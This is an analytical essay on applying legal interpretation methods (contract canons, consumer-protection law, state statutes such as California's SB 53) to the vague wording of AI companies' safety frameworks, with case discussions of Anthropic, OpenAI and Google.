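# How Legal Interpretation Should Guide the Reading of Vague AI Safety Commitments

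## What AI companies have promised, and where the wording is open

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or loss of human control. In most frameworks, the company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how it will test for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Many companies also promise to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

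In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their systems for security risks before release. That September Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by capability and attached safeguards to each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set. Legislators in the United States and the European Union then built on the companies' documents. Since 1 January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer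 that breaks its own framework.

The frameworks rely on words such as "adequate", "sufficient" and "appropriate", so two careful readers can disagree about whether a company kept its commitment. Legal interpretation is the body of methods that courts, arbitrators and officials use to settle such disagreements. Contract lawyers, treaty lawyers and technical regulators have each developed their own methods, and so have writers of forecasting questions, who must decide afterwards what counts as a "yes". These methods can give different answers for the same promise, and which ones help depends partly on how the wording is open.

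### Ambiguity, vagueness, discretion and silence

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings and the reader must choose one. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that the company will not deploy a model whose risk after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". To minimise risk is to reduce it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" means only "enough". So the sentence might require OpenAI to bring the risk back within acceptable levels, or only to reduce it as far as it reasonably can, even if it stays above those levels. The surrounding text supports the first, stricter reading, since the previous sentence gives the aim as mitigating risks to acceptable levels and the next paragraph permits deployment where the remaining risk falls within them.

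Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, tied one danger threshold to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers objected, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in the policy's public version history that the phrase could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These are different thresholds, because doubling research effort might not double progress. Five weeks later Anthropic chose the first meaning. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year. Normal progress is then a factor of nine per year, and doubled progress fits two such years into one, for a factor of 81.

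That fix was possible because the wording had two meanings and the author could pick one. Vagueness is harder to fix because a vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. The clearest example in OpenAI's document is "acceptable levels", a phrase also used in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which undertook to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Everyone understands what an acceptable risk is, but nobody could tell from the text how probable a disaster may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI gives figures for the size of the harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but none for its likelihood. It also sorts models into three tiers of capability for most risks. The tiers narrow the question but don't settle it, partly because they contain vague words of their own, such as "reasonably hardened targets", and partly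 because they measure what a model can do, whereas acceptability concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

Companies can have a good reason for vague wording. Anthropic explains in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be needed. A company that set a number today might set the wrong one. But this reason doesn't help outsiders judge whether the company has kept its commitment.

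A grant of discretion lets somebody, usually the company, make the choice. OpenAI undertakes to implement "appropriate safety mitigations", which may or may not be such a grant. "Appropriate" can work like "reasonable", as a vague standard that a court could apply over the company's objection. It can also signal that the company will choose the measures and that outsiders should defer to its choice. OpenAI more clearly keeps discretion when it writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which obliges it to do nothing. Anthropic, explaining another change in version 3.1 of its policy, noted that it remains free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". The words "we deem" make this a self-judging clause, meaning that the promisor's own judgement determines whether the condition is met. Without those words, an outsider could at least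 argue about whether a pause was appropriate.

Sometimes a company has not written the wording that its commitment depends on. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above acceptable levels in any of four categories of severe risk. One of these is harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. Under the heading for its tiers, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research" and defines no tier, so it has accepted a limit on manipulation without saying how to measure it. Monitoring after release may well suit this risk better than testing before it, as OpenAI suggests, but the promise about deployment still lacks a test, and a reader who supplies one is adding to the text.

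In practice people call all four "ambiguity", and this loose usage tends to favour the author, since it implies a choice between meanings that the author was entitled to make. A company can instead resolve doubtful wording against itself, though it is unusual to do so unforced. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous, yet still listed the delay among the instances where it had fallen short of the full letter of its policy. It also listed its replacement of some placeholder test tasks without amending the policy, acknowledging that the old text could be read as requiring an amendment. Both lapses were minor, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

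### Finding the meaning, and deciding what follows when it runs out

American legal scholars often divide the reading of an open text into interpretation and construction. Interpretation is finding out what the words mean, and construction is deciding what legal or practical effect to give them, including in cases the meaning does not settle.

The figure of 50 deaths illustrates the first job. A model likely to injure sixty people badly but kill none would still fall within OpenAI's framework, even though the figure mentions only deaths. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", and it says earlier in the document that its term for severe risks covers everything California's statute calls catastrophic. The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A careful reader can work this out from the text without taking a view on how strict AI companies ought to be.

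Suppose OpenAI's staff put the yearly chance of a model contributing to such a disaster at one in ten thousand (an invented figure) and release the model. Reading the commitment more closely won't settle whether that risk is within "acceptable levels". Somebody has to decide, and the decision depends on things outside the text: who should bear the doubt, who has the authority or knowledge to judge, and what the document is for. The old canon of reading against the drafter applies at this stage. It resolves doubt against the party that wrote the words, but only doubt that remains after interpretation.

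The distinction matters because people arguing over frameworks often present the second job as the first. A critic insists that "adequate" plainly requires more than the company did, and the company insists that it plainly does not, but both are arguing about who should win when the word's meaning doesn't settle the question. Sometimes the dispute is about meaning, as in 2026, when the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read a single clause.

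### What the statutes enforce

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deployment, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring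 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The act does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for legislators shortly before the bill passed, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The company therefore writes the rule that binds it. If its wording is vague, so is the rule, and a company that promises less faces less legal risk. Methods of interpretation matter so much under these laws mainly because a court must look for much of the answer in the defendant's own text, whereas under an ordinary safety statute it can ask what the legislature required.

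A second duty concerns what companies tell the public. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, and large developers also may not mislead about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception covers only statements. If a company honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, acts on the misreading, and announces that it has complied, it has a defence to the charge of misleading the public. The act has no matching defence for the separate violation of failing to comply with the framework, though a court could presumably consider the company's honesty when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A company's best protection against an uncharitable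 reading is therefore to persuade the court that its own reading is correct.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The legislature did not define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether one broken promise affecting five models is one violation or five. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, required independent audits and had no good-faith exception. The act ends with an instruction to construe it liberally to effectuate its purposes, but the text leaves open whether that instruction extends to the wording of a private document that the act merely tells a company to obey.

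New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in late 2025 barred companies from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul signed the bill that December and, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such prohibition and largely copies California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and each later one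 at most $3 million.

New York's act differs from California's in two ways that affect how vague wording is treated. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, which gives the attorney general some ground for objecting to a framework that is merely evasive. It also lets an office within the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the act. That power might allow the office to define some of the terms that companies have left vague, although the legislature did not direct it to.

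Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act repeats the ban on misleading statements and the duty to publish and follow a framework, and adds a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states' acts by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that they amount to a national standard in practice because the leading developers operate in all three states.

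The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code completed in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to writing and implementing a safety and security framework. Penalties come from the Act rather than the code, and a company that declines to sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

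| Law | Framework duty applies from | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 (some other duties from 1 January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
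| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice for signatories | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The Code has also shaped the companies' language. METR (2025) published a template for frameworks, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter, that moves from risk identification through risk analysis to a "risk acceptance determination". OpenAI's headings follow the same sequence, so the Code probably influenced its references to acceptable risk. A European official could reasonably consult the Code to learn what "acceptable" requires. It is less clear that a Californian judge should do so when the same words appear in a document filed under a statute that does not mention the Code.

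### Two documents side by side

In response to these laws, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second document alongside their older, voluntary one. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, to serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

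Anthropic's statutory compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover different subjects. Anthropic (2026), in an overview of its voluntary commitments, says the compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research and development. Many of the undertakings an outsider would most want to enforce are also voluntary. Anthropic undertakes to publish Risk Reports on its models and submit some of them to outside reviewers, to keep logs of all critical AI development work, and to match certain safety measures if competitors do so too. It also sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls "not hard commitments". Breaking one of these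 undertakings violates the compliance framework only if that framework repeats it. Anthropic had already placed the voluntary policy outside SB 53 when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's voluntary policy probably doesn't count as a frontier AI framework under California law, though a prosecutor could argue with some force that it does, whatever its label. California defines such a framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic describes the policy as a framework for managing catastrophic risks and says it "may serve some regulatory requirements". But the act requires a framework covering ten topics, and Anthropic has designated a different document to meet that requirement. Anthropic also says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the voluntary policy in its plain meaning, for dangers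 such as existential threats, and leaves the statutory definition to its compliance documents.

The ban on misleading statements is the better way to apply the law to the voluntary policy, because it covers what the company says about managing catastrophic risk wherever the company says it. Anthropic could violate the ban by publishing a Risk Report that described safeguards it did not have, but missing a roadmap goal it had sincerely set would not by itself be a violation. The state acts also leave other legal duties in place, so general law against deceptive business practices may apply to both the Risk Report and the roadmap.

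OpenAI has less clearly separated the commitments covered by law from the rest. Its Frontier Governance Framework states that, under California's SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". For the European Code, the same text is only a public summary of the company's safety and security framework, so European officials may look to a fuller document than the public can read. The older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, also continues. According to OpenAI, it includes internal practices that exceed current legal requirements, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A promise found only there, or one about a model too small for the statute, seems to fall outside SB 53.

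Yet OpenAI also writes that its Preparedness Framework and its California framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". If that sentence only points readers to background, the Preparedness Framework stays voluntary. If it makes the Preparedness Framework part of the California framework, then breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework becomes a failure to comply with the statutory framework, with a possible penalty of $1 million. The explicit designation of one document for California favours the first reading, as does OpenAI's description of the other as its own approach.

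There is a stronger case for treating Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework as part of the framework that SB 53 requires. The law requires a developer to describe the internal governance that ensures it carries out its framework. OpenAI's governance framework has a short section on this and refers the reader to Appendix B for more detail on how the company governs deployment. Because OpenAI relies on the appendix to cover a required subject, it would have little basis to object if the attorney general read the appendix as part of the required description. The two documents also classify capabilities differently. The governance framework uses Tiers 1 to 3, while the Preparedness Framework uses "High" and "Critical", and OpenAI has not stated in the governance framework how the two scales correspond. When OpenAI announces that a model is High in cybersecurity, outsiders have to work out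 which tier that corresponds to, and therefore which statutory promise it triggers.

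## The first view: words mean what a reasonable reader would take them to mean

On the first view, a commitment means what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, even if the company's staff privately intended something else. This reader knows the subject and has read the whole document, but has not attended the company's meetings or seen its drafts. Nearly everyone who relies on a safety framework is in that position, including customers, legislators and rival companies deciding how cautious to be.

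The main argument for the view is that the company controls the wording. Only OpenAI could have put a probability beside "acceptable levels". Companies also win trust by publishing commitments, and a company with a respected framework can argue that legislators need not impose anything stricter. If it could later rely on a private meaning, it would keep those gains and give up little in return. Private meanings are also hard to check, and staff who want to launch a model may sincerely remember having intended the more convenient meaning.

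### The objective theory of contract

American contract law mostly works this way. In 1952 a Virginia landowner named Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm to an acquaintance, Lucy, for $50,000. Zehmer later said he had been drinking and had meant it as a joke. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) Virginia's highest court made him sell, because Lucy had reasonably taken him to be serious. Under this "objective theory", a promise's meaning depends on what the promisor said and did, not what he was thinking. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that a court would hold a party to the usual meaning of its words even if twenty bishops proved that it had meant something else.

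The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, refines the theory in section 201. If both parties understood a term in the same unusual way, that understanding governs. If they understood it differently and only one of them knew what the other took it to mean, the court holds the one who knew to the other's meaning. Under section 1649 of California's Civil Code, courts similarly read an uncertain promise the way the promisor believed the promisee understood it. So a company that knew the public took "we will pause" as a firm promise could not easily defend itself by saying it had only described a plan.

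A safety framework usually isn't a contract, because a contract requires an exchange. The public, for example, gives Anthropic nothing in return for its Responsible Scaling Policy. But a California judge who must decide whether a developer complied with its own framework will need some method for reading a privately written document, and the method judges know best comes from contract law.

### What a court looks at, and in what order

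Sections 200 to 206 of the Restatement and sections 1636 to 1654 of the Civil Code suggest roughly the same sequence. A court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, unless the parties used them technically or a trade has given them a special meaning. Technical words mean what people in the field take them to mean, so a reasonable reader of a framework will sometimes have to read it as an engineer would.

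The court then reads the document as a whole, using each clause to interpret the others and trying to give every clause effect. Specific terms outweigh general ones, so an introductory statement that safety comes first would not override a later clause that permits deployment under stated conditions. If an essential term is missing, section 204 lets the court supply a reasonable one.

After reading the document, courts turn to outside evidence, such as the circumstances in which the parties wrote it and how they have behaved since. They apply default canons last. Courts do not follow this order rigidly, and they disagree most about when to admit outside evidence.

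California courts are unusually willing to admit evidence of what the parties meant. The leading case concerned a contractor that had agreed to replace the cover of a steam turbine and to "indemnify" the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, against "all loss" from injury to property. The cover fell and did about $25,000 of damage to the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had meant the clause to cover only other people's property. The trial judge remarked that the wording was classic for a clause of that kind, but ruled that its plain meaning covered the turbine too and refused to hear the evidence. Chief Justice Traynor (1968), in *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co*, reversed the decision. He wrote that words do not have "absolute and constant referents", so a judge who finds a contract clear may only be relying on his or her own linguistic habits. The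 judge must first consider, at least provisionally, all credible evidence of what the parties meant. If the wording is "reasonably susceptible" of the meaning that a party puts forward, evidence to prove that meaning is admissible.

Traynor listed earlier cases in which such evidence had changed the result. California courts had accepted that "ton" in one lease meant 2,240 pounds rather than the statutory 2,000, and that "north" in a contract dividing mining claims meant magnetic north.

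Twenty years later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, showed how far the rule reaches in *Trident Center v. Connecticut General Life Ins. Co* (1988). A partnership of sophisticated businesses had borrowed more than $56 million under a note which stated that it "shall not have the right to prepay" for the first twelve years. The partnership wanted to repay early anyway, and offered to prove that the parties had agreed it could do so for a fee. Judge Alex Kozinski thought the note could hardly have been clearer. *Oral History* (Martin and Shatz, 1996) quotes his complaint that *Pacific Gas* cast "a long shadow of uncertainty" over transactions under Californian law. But federal courts must follow state law on such questions, so he sent the case back for the evidence to be heard. *Trident* therefore applies the Californian rule despite criticizing it. The Ninth Circuit criticized the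 rule again in *In re Corey* (1989), where it said that telling parties they will be bound by the terms they sign is wiser and fairer.

Some of Kozinski's worry seems right for a safety framework. Traynor wanted the evidence because it could reveal what both parties to a bargain had understood. The readers of a framework never discussed it with the company, so an internal memo cannot show a shared understanding. But readers could see the company's blog posts, earlier versions of the policy and testimony to legislators, and a reasonable reader might well have used them. Internal documents should arguably count only against the company. They might show that it knew how the public understood a promise, which would help to hold it to that understanding under the reasoning of section 1649, but they should not supply an excuse that no reader could have discovered.

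### Reading against the drafter

If the meaning is still in doubt after all the evidence is considered, section 1654 of the Civil Code requires the court to read the words "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". Section 206 of the Restatement contains a similar preference, but it applies only to a choice among reasonable meanings.

Lawyers usually give two reasons for this canon. The drafter could have been clearer, and may have left the wording obscure in order to choose a meaning later. The other party often had no chance to bargain, as when someone buying home insurance must take the policy as the insurer wrote it or go without. Neither reason has much to do with what the parties meant, which is why courts apply the canon last. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court described it as a rule of public policy that applies only once a court has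 failed to discover the parties' intent.

The canon may not fit a document with no counterparty. Both reasons for it seem to apply, the second more strongly than usual, because the public could not negotiate the wording of OpenAI's framework or look for better terms elsewhere, as an insurance customer might. But in a contract case the court only has to choose between the two parties' readings, and the public has no single reading to offer.

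The canon of reading unclear terms against their drafter resolves ambiguity better than vagueness. Anthropic's old threshold about compressing two years of progress into one could have meant doubled research productivity or doubled progress. A court applying the canon would have chosen doubled productivity, because productivity would probably double first and bring the safeguards in sooner. But the canon doesn't settle what "acceptable levels" of risk means, because a court could always choose a stricter reading, down to no risk at all, and the canon provides no stopping point.

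Companies can also fairly complain that a court that reads every doubt against them may lead them to promise less. This complaint doesn't deserve too much weight, because a modest promise in clear words at least lets outsiders see how modest it is. Fair notice is a more serious limit when the state seeks a penalty, since a company should be able to tell beforehand what its own text will require. The canon is best used only to choose between distinct meanings that a careful reader could have found in the text.

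### Deception without a contract

Consumer-protection law also asks how a reasonable person would understand a company's words, and it applies even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, set out its test in a policy statement to Congress (FTC, 1983). Under that test, a deception case needs a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

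The second element comes close to reading against the drafter. If a claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC applies this rule without waiting for other methods to fail. It does ignore foolish readings, and its example is a buyer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would take it. A doctor reading a drug advertisement counts as an informed reader, and so presumably would a bank's security team reading a framework before buying access to a model.

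A company's main defense is that its claim was puffery, an obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, though it refused to excuse a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" amid other inflated claims. Courts often ask whether a claim is specific enough to prove false, which "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" clearly is and "Safety is core to our mission" probably isn't. Vague wording therefore protects a company here, whereas under the drafter canon it counts against the company.

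A claim that safeguards are "adequate" falls somewhere between the two. It is partly an opinion, and the FTC rarely pursues honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. But an opinion becomes actionable if the speaker does not hold it, or if a reasonable listener would take it to imply facts that are untrue. A company that calls its safeguards adequate implies that somebody assessed them. If nobody did, the company can hardly defend the claim by saying that adequacy is a matter of judgement.

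Materiality may be a bigger obstacle for safety frameworks. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but it is thinking of people choosing a product. Somebody who wants help with a tax return may not care how OpenAI handles the risk of a pandemic, although a large business customer might. California's SB 53 suits these documents better because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has a good-faith exemption that the FTC's test lacks.

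Florida has brought the most developed case of this kind. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices, which uses nearly the same test as the FTC. The Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the filing opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so." The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of falsely telling the public that ChatGPT is safe and goes through adequate safety testing. The state alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for one week instead of the months it needed, in order to launch a day before Google. It seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages and a permanent injunction.

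A puffery defence would work much better against some of the statements the state relies on than against others. "Built with safety in mind" describes an attitude. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is closer to a factual claim about the product, and the complaint also bases a separate claim of fraudulent misrepresentation on it. The allegation about testing could succeed if the state can show that OpenAI told the public something untrue about its tests, but evidence that a test was rushed would not be enough, because it proves carelessness rather than deception.

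The Florida Attorney General's complaint also alleges that Altman pledged 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against humanity, and that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent. A promise with a specific figure should be the easiest kind to enforce, but the state has paraphrased this one. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. A fifth of what OpenAI owned or had on order in 2023, spread over four years, could be a small share of its total computing power in any one year. The allegation may still be right, especially as OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, but to prove it the state would need to measure what the team received against the amount OpenAI promised.

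In September 2026 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the motion would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without independent guardrails. The first request follows from a deception claim, but the second goes well beyond correcting what OpenAI says.

The FTC has begun its own inquiry. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer-protection violations, in a probe that started that summer. The subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises the original Axios report. The agency could use these to compare what the companies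 told customers with what they knew. It has not accused either company of deception.

A consumer-protection suit against AI companies need not depend on how their promises are read. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint quotes executives' warnings about catastrophic harm but mainly argues that developing the systems they warn about is itself unlawful.

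### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro "released"?

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what the first view can settle. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental", without publishing a safety report. Developers and paying subscribers got access first, and within days anyone could use it in the free Gemini app. Critics pointed to the White House commitments of July 2023, in which Google had agreed to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the existing frontier. The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

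Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that an experimental release was limited and meant to gather feedback before a full launch. Doshi said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card, a short report on a model's properties and tests, when the model became generally available. Google published the card on 16 April, two months before general availability. Critics said it lacked detail, and in August sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety pledges. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

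Software companies have long distinguished experimental and preview versions from general availability, as Google did, and customers know that an experimental product may change or disappear. Under section 1645 of the Civil Code, technical words take the meaning that people in the business give them, so Google would have been right if the commitment had referred to "general availability".

But the commitment referred to public releases, and in ordinary usage a company has publicly released a model once anyone can open an app and use it. Google itself called this a release, even if an experimental one. The rest of the text also supports the critics' reading. The promised reports were supposed to cover a model's limitations and its fitness for deployment, and users need that information when they start using the model, even if it is labelled experimental. Google also could not easily deny that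 the model was significant, because it had introduced the model as its most intelligent yet.

Google has a better argument about timing. The commitment set no deadline, and three weeks is not obviously too long. OpenAI also took about three weeks to publish the safety report for its deep research tool, launched in February 2025. Where a contract gives no date, Californian law allows a reasonable time, but anything that can be done at once must be done immediately. Google said it had already finished its safety testing, so it could probably have published at least a summary on the first day. The rule that unclear wording is read against its drafter adds little, because the White House negotiated the wording with Google and six other companies.

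On balance, the critics were right that Google owed a report for the experimental release, and Google published it a few weeks late. The much more serious charge that Google released a frontier model and never reported on its safety would have been false.

SB 53 now settles most of this for the models it covers. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. The act makes an exception when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still call a launch experimental and claim that exception, but it would have to explain why collecting feedback was the main purpose of releasing the model to the public.

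## The second view: the company judges, within the limits of good faith

A reasonable reader can usually tell what a commitment is about, but often cannot tell how much risk is "acceptable" or which safeguards are "adequate". On the second view, the company should settle those questions, and outsiders should accept its answer if it reached that answer honestly. This view is mainly about who decides when the wording does not settle a question. Hardly anyone would let a company change the meaning of a clear term such as "before deployment".

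### Why the company might be the best judge

The company knows more about its models than anyone else does. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them, and changing one assumption about the difficulty of the test tasks moved their benchmark-based estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. A judge with a few expert witnesses would be unlikely to produce a more reliable estimate.

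The science is also unsettled. Anthropic's early policy prescribed particular tests, but the company dropped them in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or be needlessly cautious. It had also found that testing every three months led staff to put the frequency of evaluations ahead of their quality. Strictly enforcing that schedule would have kept the tests on time but made them worse. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out one of its thresholds now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider making that decision would also have to rely on subjective judgment.

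Anthropic and OpenAI both call their policies living documents, so readers had some warning that the companies would adjust the details as they learned. A safety framework is partly a research plan, and people who write research plans expect to depart from them.

Finally, strict reading may deter companies from promising anything. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, GovAI judged that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

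The first two arguments are good reasons to defer to a company on technical questions, such as whether test results reveal a dangerous capability, but not on what it promised the public. The company with the best information also has the most to lose from a cautious answer, because it may have to delay a product. The argument from deterrence is also weaker than it looks, since a promise that only the company that made it may apply could be worth little more than no promise.

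### How Anthropic and OpenAI keep the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Staff can take such a report to another executive instead, and if it concerns the officer, a board member must receive it.

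The chief executive and the officer also make the "ultimate determination" of whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

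Anthropic's judgement also controls when it must obtain an outside review. The duty applies if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Whether a model counts as highly capable depends on Anthropic's own finding about its threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. This test looks objective, but Anthropic applies it "in the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT" (the Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust).

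That last clause limits the company's discretion in two ways. Because of the word "or", any one of the four can trigger the review, so the Trust could insist on it over the chief executive's objection. Anthropic also wrote "if" rather than "only if", so an outsider could argue that a report is significantly redacted whenever it meets the objective description, even if all four insiders disagree. Anthropic more likely meant the four to decide, since it would be odd to name judges whose judgement doesn't matter, but the wording also allows the outsider's reading.

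Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

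The advisory group has the "final determination" on one question, whether a doubtful model falls under the framework. OpenAI also gives leadership "all final decisions", so the two provisions conflict unless the specific one prevails over the general one. If it does, the group can bring a model under the framework against the chief executive's wishes, but the chief executive could still approve its release.

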